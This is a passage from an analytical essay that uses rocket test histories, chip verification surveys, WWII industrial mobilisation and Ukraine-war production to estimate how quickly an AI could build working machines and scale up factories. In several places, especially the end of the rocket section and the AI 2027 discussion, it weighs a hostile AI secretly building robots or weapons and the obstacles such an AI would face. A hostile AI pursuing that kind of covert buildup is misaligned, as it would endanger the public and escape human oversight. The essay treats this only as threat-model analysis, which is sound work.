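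It is also hard to say when a machine is new. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, discusses this in a draft guide, *Probability of Failure Analysis*. Earlier flights can be a poor predictor of the next one if the rocket's structure or engines have changed a lot, or if it combines proven stages that have never flown together. Conversely, some "first" launches have a long history behind them. An article in The Space Review notes that the Atlas B, which reached orbit on its first try, was an improved version of an earlier vehicle, while Falcon 1 was new equipment from a new company.

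### The arithmetic of many parts

If a machine needs all n of its parts to work, and each works with probability p independently of the others, the machine works with probability p^n. A machine with 100 parts has a 37% chance of working if each part is 99% reliable, 90% if each is 99.9% reliable, and 99% if each is 99.99% reliable.

*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) applies this method to an imaginary two-stage rocket. It uses failure rates from the first two flights of American rockets built by experienced developers. For instance, upper-stage engines and the separation of the nose cone that protects the satellite each failed about 2% of the time. Combining the failure rates of all the engines, separations, steering systems and electronics gives a 13.4% chance that the first flight fails. The estimate falls to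 1.3% after ten flights without a failure.

Testing can find weak parts, but proving that a part is very reliable takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a part fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an engineer needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. For 100 different parts, that is 300,000 tests. No rocket developer could practically run that many, so engineers rely heavily on known physics and on parts that have worked before.

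Engineers also build in safety margins. Suppose they can predict the load on a part with a typical error of 10%, and the errors follow a bell curve. A part that can carry 20% more than the predicted load then breaks about 2.3% of the time, and 100 such parts all hold only 10% of the time. With a 40% margin, all 100 hold 99.7% of the time. An engineer who doesn't fully understand the physics can therefore often compensate by adding steel, but this is much easier for a bridge than for a rocket, which has to lift its own weight. Day (2006) observes in *Our rockets always blow up* that an aeroplane can glide to a landing after losing an engine, while a rocket that loses one crashes.

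Some newer rockets avoid that by carrying spare engines, a form of redundancy. If either of two 99% reliable parts is enough, and they fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000 uses. A machine with 100 such pairs works 99% of the time, compared with 37% for a machine with 100 single parts. But if one failure in ten disables both parts of a pair, the figure drops to about 90%. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) gives an example of how one failure can lead to the loss of both parts, in which a crew responds to a failed engine by shutting down the good one.

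The European rocket Ariane 5 failed in this way on its first flight, in 1996. It carried two guidance computers in case one broke, but both ran the same software from the older Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a faster path, which produced a number too large for the software to handle, and both computers shut down. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. A ground simulation of the new flight path would have revealed the error.

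Multiplying the reliability of parts therefore leaves out important causes of failure. Williams, Ross and Nieberding studied past launch failures for NASA and found that the main root causes were human mistakes rather than unreliable components. Cross and Vesely add that standard risk models usually describe a mature rocket, whose builders have already corrected early design and assembly errors. For an average new rocket, the chance of failure on the first flight can be ten times the figure for a mature one.

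### Machines that worked the first time

The first atomic bomb is probably the most famous example of a machine that worked on the first try. On 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity, scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert with a force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. The bomb used implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides.

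By the Trinity test, Los Alamos had been experimenting with implosion for two years and had used more than 20,000 explosive castings. Many of the experiments used other metals in place of plutonium, so the scientists could study the compression repeatedly. Two days before Trinity, a full-scale rehearsal without plutonium seemed to show that the bomb would fail. The physicist Hans Bethe spent the night checking the theory of the experiment and found that the measurement was misleading, because even a perfect implosion would have given the same reading. The scientists were still far from certain about the result, and their bets on the bomb's force ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT.

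An earlier plutonium design had failed before anyone built it. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. In 1944, physicists tested the first samples made in a reactor and found that they gave off so many stray neutrons that the bomb would have blown itself apart before the two pieces had fully joined. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen, but the laboratory needed a sample to find out how bad the problem was.

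The gun did work with uranium, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one before. This is the strongest case for replacing a full trial with analysis. The mechanism was simple, and the scientists had fired the gun with harmless materials and measured how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction. They also had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so a test would have used it up. The Manhattan Project, which made both bombs, employed well over 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, most of which went into producing the uranium and plutonium.

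NASA's Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, also flew successfully on its first launch, in November 1967. NASA had planned to test the rocket's three stages one at a time, but George Mueller, who ran its crewed programme, decided to launch them all together. Saturn V cost about $6.4 billion. Before that launch, NASA had flown smaller Saturn rockets 13 times, some with nearly the same upper stage. Engineers had fired the main engine about 2,000 times in one programme alone, to stop the flames inside it from becoming unstable. Nobody could calculate which fuel injector would keep the flames steady, so the engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and watched whether the flames steadied again.

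The second Saturn V flight went much worse. A fuel line to one of the second-stage engines broke, and because of crossed wires, the command to shut that engine down also stopped a healthy one. On the ground, air had liquefied around the cold fuel line and damped its vibration, but without air in space, the line vibrated until it broke. Engineers confirmed the cause by testing the line in a vacuum chamber. They could have run that test before the flight if anyone had thought of it.

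The Space Shuttle first flew to orbit in April 1981 with two astronauts aboard, without an earlier uncrewed orbital test. Its development cost roughly $10 billion, and preparation included five glide landings and more than 100,000 seconds of engine firing. During re-entry, a control flap had to tilt about twice as far as predicted to keep the nose at the right angle, because the calculations had not fully accounted for how very hot air behaves. The flap's range of motion had enough margin to make up for the error.

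### Machines that took several tries

Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, needed fourteen flights to return its first photographs. Its satellites photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film in a capsule for an aircraft to catch. Launches began in February 1959 under the cover name Discoverer. The thirteenth flight returned the first capsule, which held no film. The fourteenth, in August 1960, returned photographs of more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights had covered.

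Corona's failures had many causes. Some rockets did not reach orbit, one capsule came down near the Norwegian Arctic instead of Hawaii, and the acetate film became brittle in the vacuum and tore. A flight often reveals only the first fault, because engineers cannot learn that the film will tear if the satellite never reaches orbit. If a machine has five hidden faults and each ends the flight, its builders may need six flights to get one success. On the ground, engineers can test for all five faults at once, so money and hired labour can save much more time there than in flight testing. But Corona's managers launched about every six weeks, so fourteen flights took eighteen months, less time than SpaceX needed for four.

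SpaceX spent about $90 million developing Falcon 1. On the first flight, a corroded nut let fuel leak, and the fuel caught fire. On the second, fuel sloshed in the upper stage until the rocket lost control. The third flight used an improved engine, which kept pushing slightly after shutdown, so the lower stage hit the upper one as they separated. Air pressure had hidden that leftover thrust in ground tests, so the fault, like the one in the Saturn V's fuel line, appeared only in a vacuum.

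SpaceX has run many full trials to develop Starship, the largest rocket ever built. The company tested prototypes in Texas from 2019 to 2021, according to Profile's *SpaceX не выполнила "двойной захват" ускорителя и корабля в 15-м пуске Starship* (2026), and first launched the complete rocket in April 2023. *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight* (Cardenas and Donaldson, 2025) describes a series of upper-stage explosions, including two over the Caribbean and one during a ground test. SpaceX traced one of these losses to vibrations several times stronger in flight than on the ground.

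A redesigned Starship first flew in May 2026. Its upper stage flew with fewer engines than planned but still reached its target in the Indian Ocean, according to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026). On the next flight, in July, only five of the thirteen engines needed to land the booster ignited, according to Sibnet's *SpaceX провела испытательный полет корабля Starship*. Profile reports that Starship first reached a stable orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September.

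Starship's fifteenth flight, in November, partly succeeded. The booster had a guidance and control fault, so SpaceX let it fall into the Gulf of Mexico, but the upper stage returned intact to the launch tower after more than 22 hours, according to Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico* reports that SpaceX had put at least $15 billion of its own money into Starship by then.

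| Machine | First success | Physical tests beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb | 1st full trial | Two years of implosion experiments |
| Uranium bomb | 1st full trial | Gun firings and measurements of uranium |
| Saturn V | 1st flight | 13 flights of smaller Saturns, thousands of engine firings |
| Space Shuttle | 1st orbital flight | Glide landings, over 100,000 seconds of engine firing |
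| Falcon 1 | 4th flight | Engine and stage firings |
| Corona | 14th flight | Earlier launches of its first stage as a missile |
| Starship | 14th flight, for a stable orbit | Prototype flights and engine firings |

SpaceX deliberately kept Starship's test flights just short of a stable orbit so that a broken ship would fall back to Earth, which means the first thirteen flights don't count as thirteen failures to reach one. But SpaceX has never recovered both stages from the same flight, so by that standard Starship has not yet succeeded. The company also chose to look for faults in flight. According to the FAA's draft guide, developers who follow this "fail fast, fail forward" approach generally have more failures in early flights than those who try to fix weaknesses before launch.

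### How often new rockets fail

Day counted the first orbital launch attempts of 48 rocket families up to 2006 and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. The count includes rockets from the 1950s, when very few people knew how to build one. The Space Review's *First flight facts* therefore looks only at rockets launched between 1980 and March 2002 that were not directly derived from earlier ones. Of their 29 first flights, 14 (48%) failed, about eight times the failure rate for all launches.

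Experienced companies failed on 33% of these first flights, and novices failed on 73%. Cross and Vesely found only 15 failures in 151 first and second flights, but they excluded novices and counted a rocket as new even if only its engine or upper stage had changed.

| New rockets included | Share of flights that failed |
|---|---|
| Truly new, novice companies, first flights | 73% |
| Truly new, experienced companies, first flights | 33% |
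| New or modified, experienced American developers, first two flights | 10% |

If an AI could give a novice rocket company everything an experienced one knows, the failure rate on first flights might fall from 73% to 33%, a large improvement that would still leave many failures. A superintelligence might do better than any experienced company. But experienced companies also have proven suppliers, test stands and more money, so knowledge explains only part of the gap in failure rates.

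Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) lists the early flights of 22 rockets that it considers brand new, starting in 1990. Eleven succeeded on their first flight, five on their second, three on their third and one on its fourth. These 20 rockets needed an average of 1.7 flights to achieve their first success. The other two, the Brazilian VLS and the American Conestoga, had no successful flights in the table.

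A perfect designer would therefore have saved most of these programmes no more than one flight. Most of the time goes into reaching the first launch. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025) reports that Relativity Space raised over $1.3 billion and spent seven or eight years developing its Terran 1 rocket, then cancelled it after a partial failure on its first flight. Better thinking could probably have shortened those years, but much of the work consists of building and testing engines and tanks, each with its own iterations.

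Seradata's table also shows that failures cluster. Five of the ten rockets that flew again after a failed first flight failed a second time, compared with one failure among the ten that flew again after a success. The sample is small, but some developers seem to have had much deeper problems than others, and finding one fault often seems to have left others in place.

Seradata saw signs of improvement, since only three of the ten new rockets that flew from 2000 onwards failed on their first flight. More recent launches have had mixed results. Blue Origin's large New Glenn reached orbit on its first try in early 2025, while the German company Isar Aerospace's Spectrum failed shortly after lift-off, according to Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025). Isar had raised more than $420 million by 2025, but its first flight lasted about 30 seconds. Gilmour Space's Eris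 lost thrust after 14 seconds, and Space One's Kairos failed on both of its launches in 2024. Even across all orbital launches, the failure rate is above 5% and has not improved much in fifty years, according to Todd, Feast and colleagues' *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (2024).

### How often new chips work

Very few chips achieve first-silicon success, the industry's term for being ready for production the first time a factory makes them, even though engineers spend about half of a typical project checking the design. Chip designers ought to do better than rocket builders, because they fully specify a digital chip's logic before manufacture and can therefore simulate it on a computer.

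For about twenty years, roughly 30% of chip projects got the design right the first time it was manufactured, but this fell to 24% in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12* (2023). Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts the figure at 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026. The other projects needed at least one more "spin", which means correcting the design and manufacturing it again. A spin usually takes months because the factory has to make new masks and run new silicon wafers through hundreds of steps.

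The fall may be smaller than it looks. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. The 2026 survey included 320 people working on custom chips. An especially large number worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. If all 320 answered the question, 5% would be 16 people. A chip that needs another spin may also have worked fairly well the first time and missed only its target for speed or power.

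Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the fall to 14% was especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers. The gap resembles the one between novice and experienced rocket companies. It probably reflects a lack of knowledge more than a lack of equipment, because both kinds of chip designer can use the same factories.

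Better thinking could prevent many extra spins, because errors in the logic are still a major cause and in principle every one of them could be found before manufacture. In the 2022 survey, logic errors were the leading cause, and most of them came from design mistakes and from specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. But nobody can simulate every state of a chip with billions of transistors running real software. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a finished chip can fail even when every block has passed its own checks, because hardware, software and power supply interact in ways that nobody wrote down.

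Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as a sensor's voltage, depend on the exact physical properties of the manufactured chip, so checking the logic is not enough. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the smallest designs needed another spin because of analogue faults. Chip designers already use AI to write tests and find errors, but the surveys do not show how much it helps, because chips became more complicated at the same time.

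### When analysis can replace a full trial

Nearly all the failures described above had causes that someone could have found on the ground. A test in a vacuum chamber would have shown that Corona's film became brittle, an inspection could have caught Falcon 1's corroded nut, and one more simulation would have revealed Ariane 5's fault. This supports the view that a much better engineer would get most machines right the first time. That view also fits Williams and colleagues' finding that human mistakes cause most launch failures, since an AI might make fewer mistakes, or at least notice people's.

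But this argument relies on hindsight. The right test is obvious once investigators know that a fuel line broke because no air surrounded it, but before the flight it was one of thousands of possible tests, and engineers could not do all of them. A better thinker would choose tests better, but it would still have to run them, and it might not think of some faults. The FAA's draft guide warns that a new vehicle's reliability is typically far below what its designers aimed for until the system is very mature.

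The physics also has to be known well enough to calculate. Los Alamos could trust the uranium bomb because it could measure the few important quantities in a laboratory. Nobody could calculate how the flames in the Saturn V's engine would behave, so NASA needed thousands of firings even though its engineers understood combustion in general. A modern computer would reduce that number, and a superintelligence would reduce it further, but nobody can say by how much without trying them on a new engine. The same uncertainty applies to molecular machines.

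The Soviet Union's N-1 rocket had the same job as Saturn V, which was to send people to the Moon. Its designers had less money and never fired the complete first stage, with its 30 engines, on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the Soviet Union gave up on the rocket. The main difference was probably money for testing rather than the engineers' intelligence. NASA could pay for test stands and for hundreds of thousands of people to build and test Saturn V's parts. This work was enormously expensive, but the tests took the place of failed launches.

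Famous projects are a biased sample. Trinity, Saturn V and the Shuttle were government projects with huge budgets and strong reasons to avoid failure, and they became famous partly because they worked. Few people remember Conestoga, which failed on its only flight. Even complete lists of launches leave out companies that ran out of money before their first launch. According to The Space Review, novice companies fail less often on their third launch partly because many do not survive the second.

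Selection can also make failure look more common than it is. Test flights that explode get more attention than those that succeed, and a company that can afford to lose rockets may launch before it has finished its analysis. SpaceX considered another Starship flight cheaper than more preparation, so the explosions don't show that more preparation would have missed the faults.

An AI's chance of success would therefore depend on what it was building and whether it could test openly. If it used proven parts well within their limits, it could reasonably expect a new combination of them to work on the first or second try. If it needed a new kind of engine or material, it would first have to run many smaller tests, which are hard to hide. A hostile AI that skipped those tests to stay secret would face the risk of failure that NASA and Los Alamos had spent years reducing.

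## Wartime production: how fast industry has scaled up under pressure

Even with a working prototype, an AI would need factories to make robots or weapons in large numbers. People who expect production to grow quickly often cite the Second World War. American factories delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 95,000 in 1944, and many of the workers had never built an aircraft before. If human managers could do that, AI managers might do it faster.

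### The case for repeating it

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, made this argument on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel. The robot industry makes a few hundred thousand machines a year, while the car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles and takes in over $2 trillion. Shulman calculates that car factories converted to robots could produce about a billion human-sized ones a year, if they turned out the same total weight of machinery. (At 1.5 tonnes per car, that allows 90 kilograms per robot.)

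Until there were enough robots, people would do the manual work under AI coaching, as in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario. Shulman thinks even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, which the AI could take over. He suggests that such coaching, together with moving office workers into manual jobs, could raise output five or ten times. But he calls this naive because it ignores the delay in building new tools for all those workers. The war shows how long such delays can be.

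The comparison by weight is also too generous. Much of a car is pressed sheet steel, while a robot needs dozens of motors and precise gears. A press that stamps car doors cannot cut gears, so a converted factory would need a lot of new equipment.

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, describes such a conversion. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where an AI plans the factories and governments waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. The AI directs every detail of their construction work. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that the conversion goes about five times as fast as in the war, but calls this a very uncertain guess.

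Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, two of the scenario's creators, explained their reasoning in an interview with Patel. The fastest conversion they could find was American car companies' switch to making bombers, which took about three years from the first decision to a rate of one bomber an hour. Alexander called it "kind of a comedy of errors" and guessed that superintelligent managers, backed by a government determined to beat China, could do it three times as fast, in about a year. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo returned to a factor of about five, which would mean about seven months, though neither factor comes from a calculation.

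Kokotajlo also told Patel that a million robots a month was only four times Tesla's car output. Tesla made about 1.8 million cars in 2024, or 150,000 a month, so the ratio is closer to seven. Patel objected that humanoid robots are far more complicated than wartime bombers, and Alexander replied that modern car factories are also more sophisticated than those of 1940. Both are right, but nobody knows whether the two differences cancel out.

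### What the factories and shipyards delivered

The aircraft figures below come from the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*. The ship figures come from the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946) and cover yards working for the Commission, which mostly built cargo ships. Deadweight tonnage is the weight a ship can carry.

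| Year | Military aircraft | Of which heavy bombers | Ships | Million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 54 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 319 | 103 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,618 | 760 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,616 | 1,949 | 19.3 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 16,334 | 1,786 | 16.3 |
| 1945 (aircraft to August, ships to June) | 45,377 | 6,706 | 697 | 7.0 |

The number of aircraft understates the growth in production because the mix changed. Trainers fell from 45% of the total in 1940 to 8% in 1944, while the number of heavy bombers rose more than 250-fold.

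Aircraft production grew fastest before the United States entered the war. Monthly output rose from 255 aircraft in January 1940 to 2,128 in November 1941, the last full month before the attack on Pearl Harbor, doubling about every seven months. Between December 1941 and the peak of 9,086 in March 1944, it doubled about every fourteen months. A small industry is easier to double than a large one, and demand eventually ran out too. By the spring of 1944, factories were building more aircraft than the forces could use, according to GlobalSecurity's *World War II*.

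Even with wartime powers, the US government missed some of its production targets. President Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, and the factories delivered 79% and 68% of those numbers. The shipyards exceeded their target, delivering more than 27 million tons of shipping over the same two years when Roosevelt had asked for 24 million, 21 times the 1941 output. Tonnage fell in 1944 because the yards had moved on to military vessels, which carry little cargo for their size.

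The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about as fast each year as American aircraft production did in 1941. Kokotajlo pointed Rodriguez to the growth in computing power as evidence of what ordinary people can do without a war. But part of that growth comes from better chips, so the number of machines has grown more slowly than the computing power.

### Willow Run

The bomber-an-hour factory was Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford made the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by another company, Consolidated. Ford put up a huge new building on farmland at the government's expense instead of converting a car factory, but it adapted its existing staff, methods and supplier network to make bombers.

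Construction began in the spring of 1941, and the first complete bombers came out in the autumn of 1942, about a year and a half later. Consolidated was building the same aircraft at its old plant in San Diego and at a new one in Fort Worth, Texas, which it had begun at about the same time as Ford began Willow Run. *Aircraft and Equipment* gives the output of all three (the Fort Worth figures here include a transport version of the B-24):

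| Year | Ford, Willow Run | Consolidated, San Diego | Consolidated, Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0 | 169 | 0 |
| 1942 | 24 | 1,123 | 50 |
| 1943 | 1,291 | 2,345 | 1,233 |
| 1944 | 3,991 | 2,450 | 1,751 |
| 1945 (to August) | 1,486 | 631 | 0 |

By the end of 1943, Ford had delivered 1,315 bombers and the San Diego plant more than 3,600. In 1944 Ford far outproduced San Diego, averaging 333 bombers a month, or one every 2.2 hours around the clock. So Ford's plant reached a bomber an hour only in its best months, and only if you count just the hours it was operating.

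Critics nicknamed Willow Run "Will It Run" during its slow start. Consolidated's mechanics had been fitting parts together by hand, and the company's drawings were not precise enough for mass production, so Ford's engineers had to redo thousands of them. Ford shaped many parts with hard steel dies, which suit a car that stays the same for a year. But the Army kept changing the bomber in response to combat, and a change could make an expensive die useless. The plant was also far from Detroit, with little housing nearby, and many workers quit.

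An AI could have redrawn the parts in days and warned against using the dies, but it could not have known in 1941 what the Army would learn in combat in 1943, and the workers would still have needed housing.

The Fort Worth figures suggest that Ford's blunders were not the main cause of the delay. Consolidated already knew how to build the B-24, yet its new plant there made about as few as Ford's in 1942 and slightly fewer in 1943. The comparison is imperfect because Ford also supplied kits of parts that Fort Worth assembled. Even so, a new plant seems to have normally taken two years to go from bare ground to a hundred bombers a month, whether or not the company had built the aircraft before.

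People therefore spent roughly the first half of Alexander's three years building and equipping the factory, and the second half getting it to work properly. Perfect management that eliminated the second half would have made the project twice as fast. To make it three times as fast, an AI would also have to shorten the building and equipping by a third, and to make it five times as fast, by 60%. Starting with an existing car factory would save much of the construction, but somebody would still have to make and install the new machines.

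### Liberty ships

Shipbuilders, whose product was much simpler, sped up more than aircraft makers. In 1936 only 10 U.S. yards, with 46 building berths, could produce large ocean-going ships, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943* (1943). By the end of 1941 there were 40 yards, and at the peak almost 80 yards held contracts with the Commission and employed 702,000 people.

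More than half of the ships they delivered in 1942 and 1943 were Liberty ships, cargo vessels of an almost completely standard design. The average time to build one fell quickly:

| Date | Average building time |
|---|---|
| First ships, late 1941 | About 245 days |
| June 1942 | 122 days |
| December 1942 | 55 days |
| December 1943 | 39 days |

The main change was prefabrication. In a traditional yard, workers put a ship together piece by piece on the berth, where only a limited number could work at once. In a Liberty yard, crews built large sections elsewhere, side by side, and cranes lifted them into place. Workers also welded the plates together, which was quicker than riveting them. If a ship needed the berth for the whole 245 days, one berth could produce 1.5 ships a year, and at 39 days it could produce nine. Better organisation therefore replaced a scarce physical input, because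 the Commission would otherwise have had to build six times as many berths. The faster method also required cranes, assembly areas and people working around the clock, seven days a week.

The Liberty ship's design also worked around a shortage of steam turbines. Modern cargo ships used turbines, but too few factories could make them, so the Liberty ship had an old-fashioned piston engine that more firms could build. It reached only about 11 knots, while its successor, the Victory ship, had turbines and could reach 18.5. The Commission reports that the shortage of turbine machinery held back its faster ships through 1942 and most of 1943, until manufacturers had expanded. The older engine got ships to sea about two years earlier, but they were slower, and turbine makers still needed those two years to expand.

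### The experience curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a regular percentage each time total production doubled. This is the experience curve:

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

Here c(n) is the labour, or the cost, of the nth unit, and b sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of n multiplies c(n) by 2^(−b). Wright found a reduction of about 20% per doubling, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth takes 64,000 and the thousandth takes about 10,800.

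Building times for Liberty ships followed a similar curve. The yards had delivered 544 ships by the end of 1942, when the average ship took 55 days to build, and 1,776 by the end of 1943, when it took 39. Total production had doubled 1.7 times, so building time fell by about 18% per doubling. In the first year, counting from the first two ships, it fell by about 17% per doubling. These percentages do not measure savings in labour, because a yard can also shorten building time by putting more people on each ship.

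Alexander appealed to the experience curve when he told Patel that anyone making a million of something would get very good at making it. That is probably true, but the curve only describes how cost changes as production accumulates. A company still has to build the factories for the first million robots before it can benefit from having made them.

The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify. If production doubles every nine months, total production to date also doubles about every nine months, so a cost that falls 20% with each doubling of total production falls about 20% every nine months. An economist could not tell from these figures whether the cost fell because of practice or because of something else that changed over the same months, such as new equipment.

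The cause of falling costs matters for AI because it affects how quickly robots could become cheaper. If practice lowers costs, a factory that makes robots five times as fast also improves five times as fast. If new machinery lowers them, improvement can go only as fast as somebody builds and installs it. If the cause is slow outside changes, such as suppliers sorting out their own problems, speeding up production may just mean making more robots while they are still expensive.

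### How much the wartime workers learned

Liberty ships became a standard example of learning by doing because the yards built the same design over and over. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, tested this using National Archives records of how much the yards had invested and how well the ships had held up, which earlier researchers had lacked good data on. Including the new investment figures considerably changed the estimated rate of learning. Thompson also found that part of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality.

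His draft from four years earlier, Thompson (1997), made a stronger claim about Calship, one of the largest yards. He concluded that more equipment per worker and lower quality, together with new production methods and fuller use of the yard, explained virtually all of the increase in output per worker. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. A crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can spread to the next plate, and a few Liberty ships broke in two.

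The published version is safer to rely on, and it allows for some learning. Thompson's results still weaken the idea that workers can become several times more productive just by repeating a job under good instruction. Much of the gain came from cranes and other equipment that someone had to build first. An AI might have improved quality, since better knowledge of steel and welding would have prevented many of the cracks.

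The economic historian Alexander Field goes further and argues that total factor productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell during the war, because output rose enormously but the inputs of labour and equipment rose even more. Factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, waited for scarce materials such as rubber, and hoarded whatever they could get. Field credits the production record mostly to the industrial capacity the country had already built by 1941.

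Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, found the opposite in individual aircraft plants. When the government ordered more aircraft, productivity rose, mostly in the plants already closest to full capacity. He calls this "learning by necessity". The plants improved their methods, gave work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism.

Simply comparing busy and less busy plants would not have shown this, because the government may have sent its orders to the best plants. Ilzetzki therefore looked at changes in orders caused by changes in military strategy. A shift towards long-range bombing of Germany, for example, would bring a bomber plant more orders regardless of how well it was run.

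Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a car factory stops production, spends a year retooling and then makes bombers, using a little less labour per bomber each month. The bomber line becomes steadily more productive, as Ilzetzki found. But over the whole war the factory may have got less out of its people and machines than if it had kept making cars, which is Field's point.

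Ilzetzki's result is more encouraging than Field's for people who expect a lot from AI managers. Good management can improve methods, outsourcing and attendance, and the plants found these gains only when they had to. A manager with unlimited attention might have found them without the pressure. Alexander imagines something like this, with a separate copy of an AI working full-time on each of the 10,000 parts in a rocket's supply chain. But a car industry that suddenly switched to making robots would also suffer the losses Field describes. Kokotajlo and Alexander propose making that switch faster than anyone has before, which would give suppliers less time to adjust.

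### Where an AI would get the same advantages

The American war economy had several advantages besides good management. An AI trying to scale up industry as quickly could get some of them by thinking, but for others it would depend on governments, owners or what earlier generations had built.

| Wartime advantage | Could an AI supply it? |
|---|---|
| Simple, standard designs | Yes, mostly by thinking |
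| Coordination of suppliers and factories | Yes, if firms share information and follow its plans |
| Training for new workers | Partly, and better for some skills than for others |
| Orders placed years in advance | Only if owners or governments pay |
| Power to divert labour and materials | Only if governments grant it |
| Tolerance of waste and risk | Only if owners and governments accept it |
| Spare workers | No, though AI might create them by replacing office staff |
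| Factories, machine tools and steel | No, they must exist already or take time to build |

Measuring the speed of US mobilisation from December 1941 leaves out years of preparation. In 1937 the Maritime Commission planned to build 50 ships a year for ten years. It doubled the planned rate in 1939 and kept doubling it until it reached 400 ships a year in 1941. Aircraft makers had two years of large orders from Britain, France and the US government before Pearl Harbor. When the United States entered the war, many of the plants behind the famous production figures of 1943 already existed or were under construction.

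About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, so the new factories could at first hire without taking people from other work. When that supply ran out, the government used orders to move labour, deciding which work would go undone. It stopped civilian car production in February 1942, which freed both workers and factories. When West Coast yards ran short of workers for an urgent type of ship, the Maritime Commission got them priority from the agency that controlled wartime labour.

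*AI 2027* assumes such powers. Its AI has the support of both governments, and its zones have few rules. This makes the fast conversion more plausible, but it also means that much of the speed comes from political decisions. A hostile AI acting alone would lack these powers. It also could not hide a workforce of 702,000, so Timothy B. Lee's objection about factory permits and curious officials would fully apply.

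Tolerating waste also led to financial losses that not every owner would accept. The Maritime Commission spent $13 billion on ships and had to cancel 132 of them when Japan surrendered. A government at war accepts losses that today's memory makers seem wary of, but an AI company with enough money might accept them too.

Wartime industry had already made some of the gains that people expect from AI. Managers trained large numbers of novices by dividing skilled trades into small jobs, such as making one kind of weld all day. The yards worked around the clock, and the government removed many of the usual obstacles. To be five times faster than wartime managers, an AI would have to find further gains, for example by avoiding design mistakes and ordering the right machine tools from the beginning. Such gains probably exist, since the wartime managers had only telephones, paper and slide rules.

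### Drones and artillery shells

The war in Ukraine shows how much the speed of scaling up depends on the product. By Ukrainian officials' accounts, the country made a few thousand drones in 2022 and well over a million in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. On those figures, output grew a few hundredfold from 2022 to 2024, while total American aircraft production grew 16-fold between 1940 and 1944. The Ukrainian figures are hard to check, and most of the drones are small machines that cost a few hundred dollars, so they are not comparable with bombers.

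Western countries had much more trouble with artillery shells, although they are far richer and nobody was bombing their factories. The United States made about 14,000 155-millimetre shells a month when the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. By early 2025 it made about 40,000 a month, less than a threefold increase in three years. The US Army had aimed for 100,000 a month by late 2025 but later moved that target into 2026. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells between March 2023 and March 2024 and delivered about half of them on time.

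A small drone consists mostly of parts that factories, largely in China, were already making by the million for hobbyists and consumer electronics. Ukrainian workshops bought the motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards and assembled them. A new workshop needs benches, soldering irons and people who can learn the job in weeks, so hundreds of firms could start at once. If a design fails at the front, its makers can change it within days. Ukraine only had to scale up assembly, because other countries had done the slow work of building component factories years earlier.

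An artillery shell is a fairly simple object, but its main ingredients are not consumer goods. Its body is a heavy steel forging, which takes large presses to make, and its filling and propellant come from a few chemical plants. The United States stopped making TNT, a common filling, in the 1980s. The Army didn't order a new plant until late 2024, and it will take years to build. Explosives factories also have to meet strict safety rules and stand far from houses. European manufacturers remembered how demand had collapsed after the Cold War, so they were slow to expand until governments signed long contracts.

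An AI could have designed better drones and revised the designs faster, and the workshops could have used them almost immediately. For shells, its best advice would have been to order the TNT plant in 2022 or to find an explosive filling that existing plants could make. Neither would have produced many extra shells in the first year. Hiring more people would have done little more, because they would have had no explosive to put in the shells.

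## Robot factories: how quickly machines could build more machines

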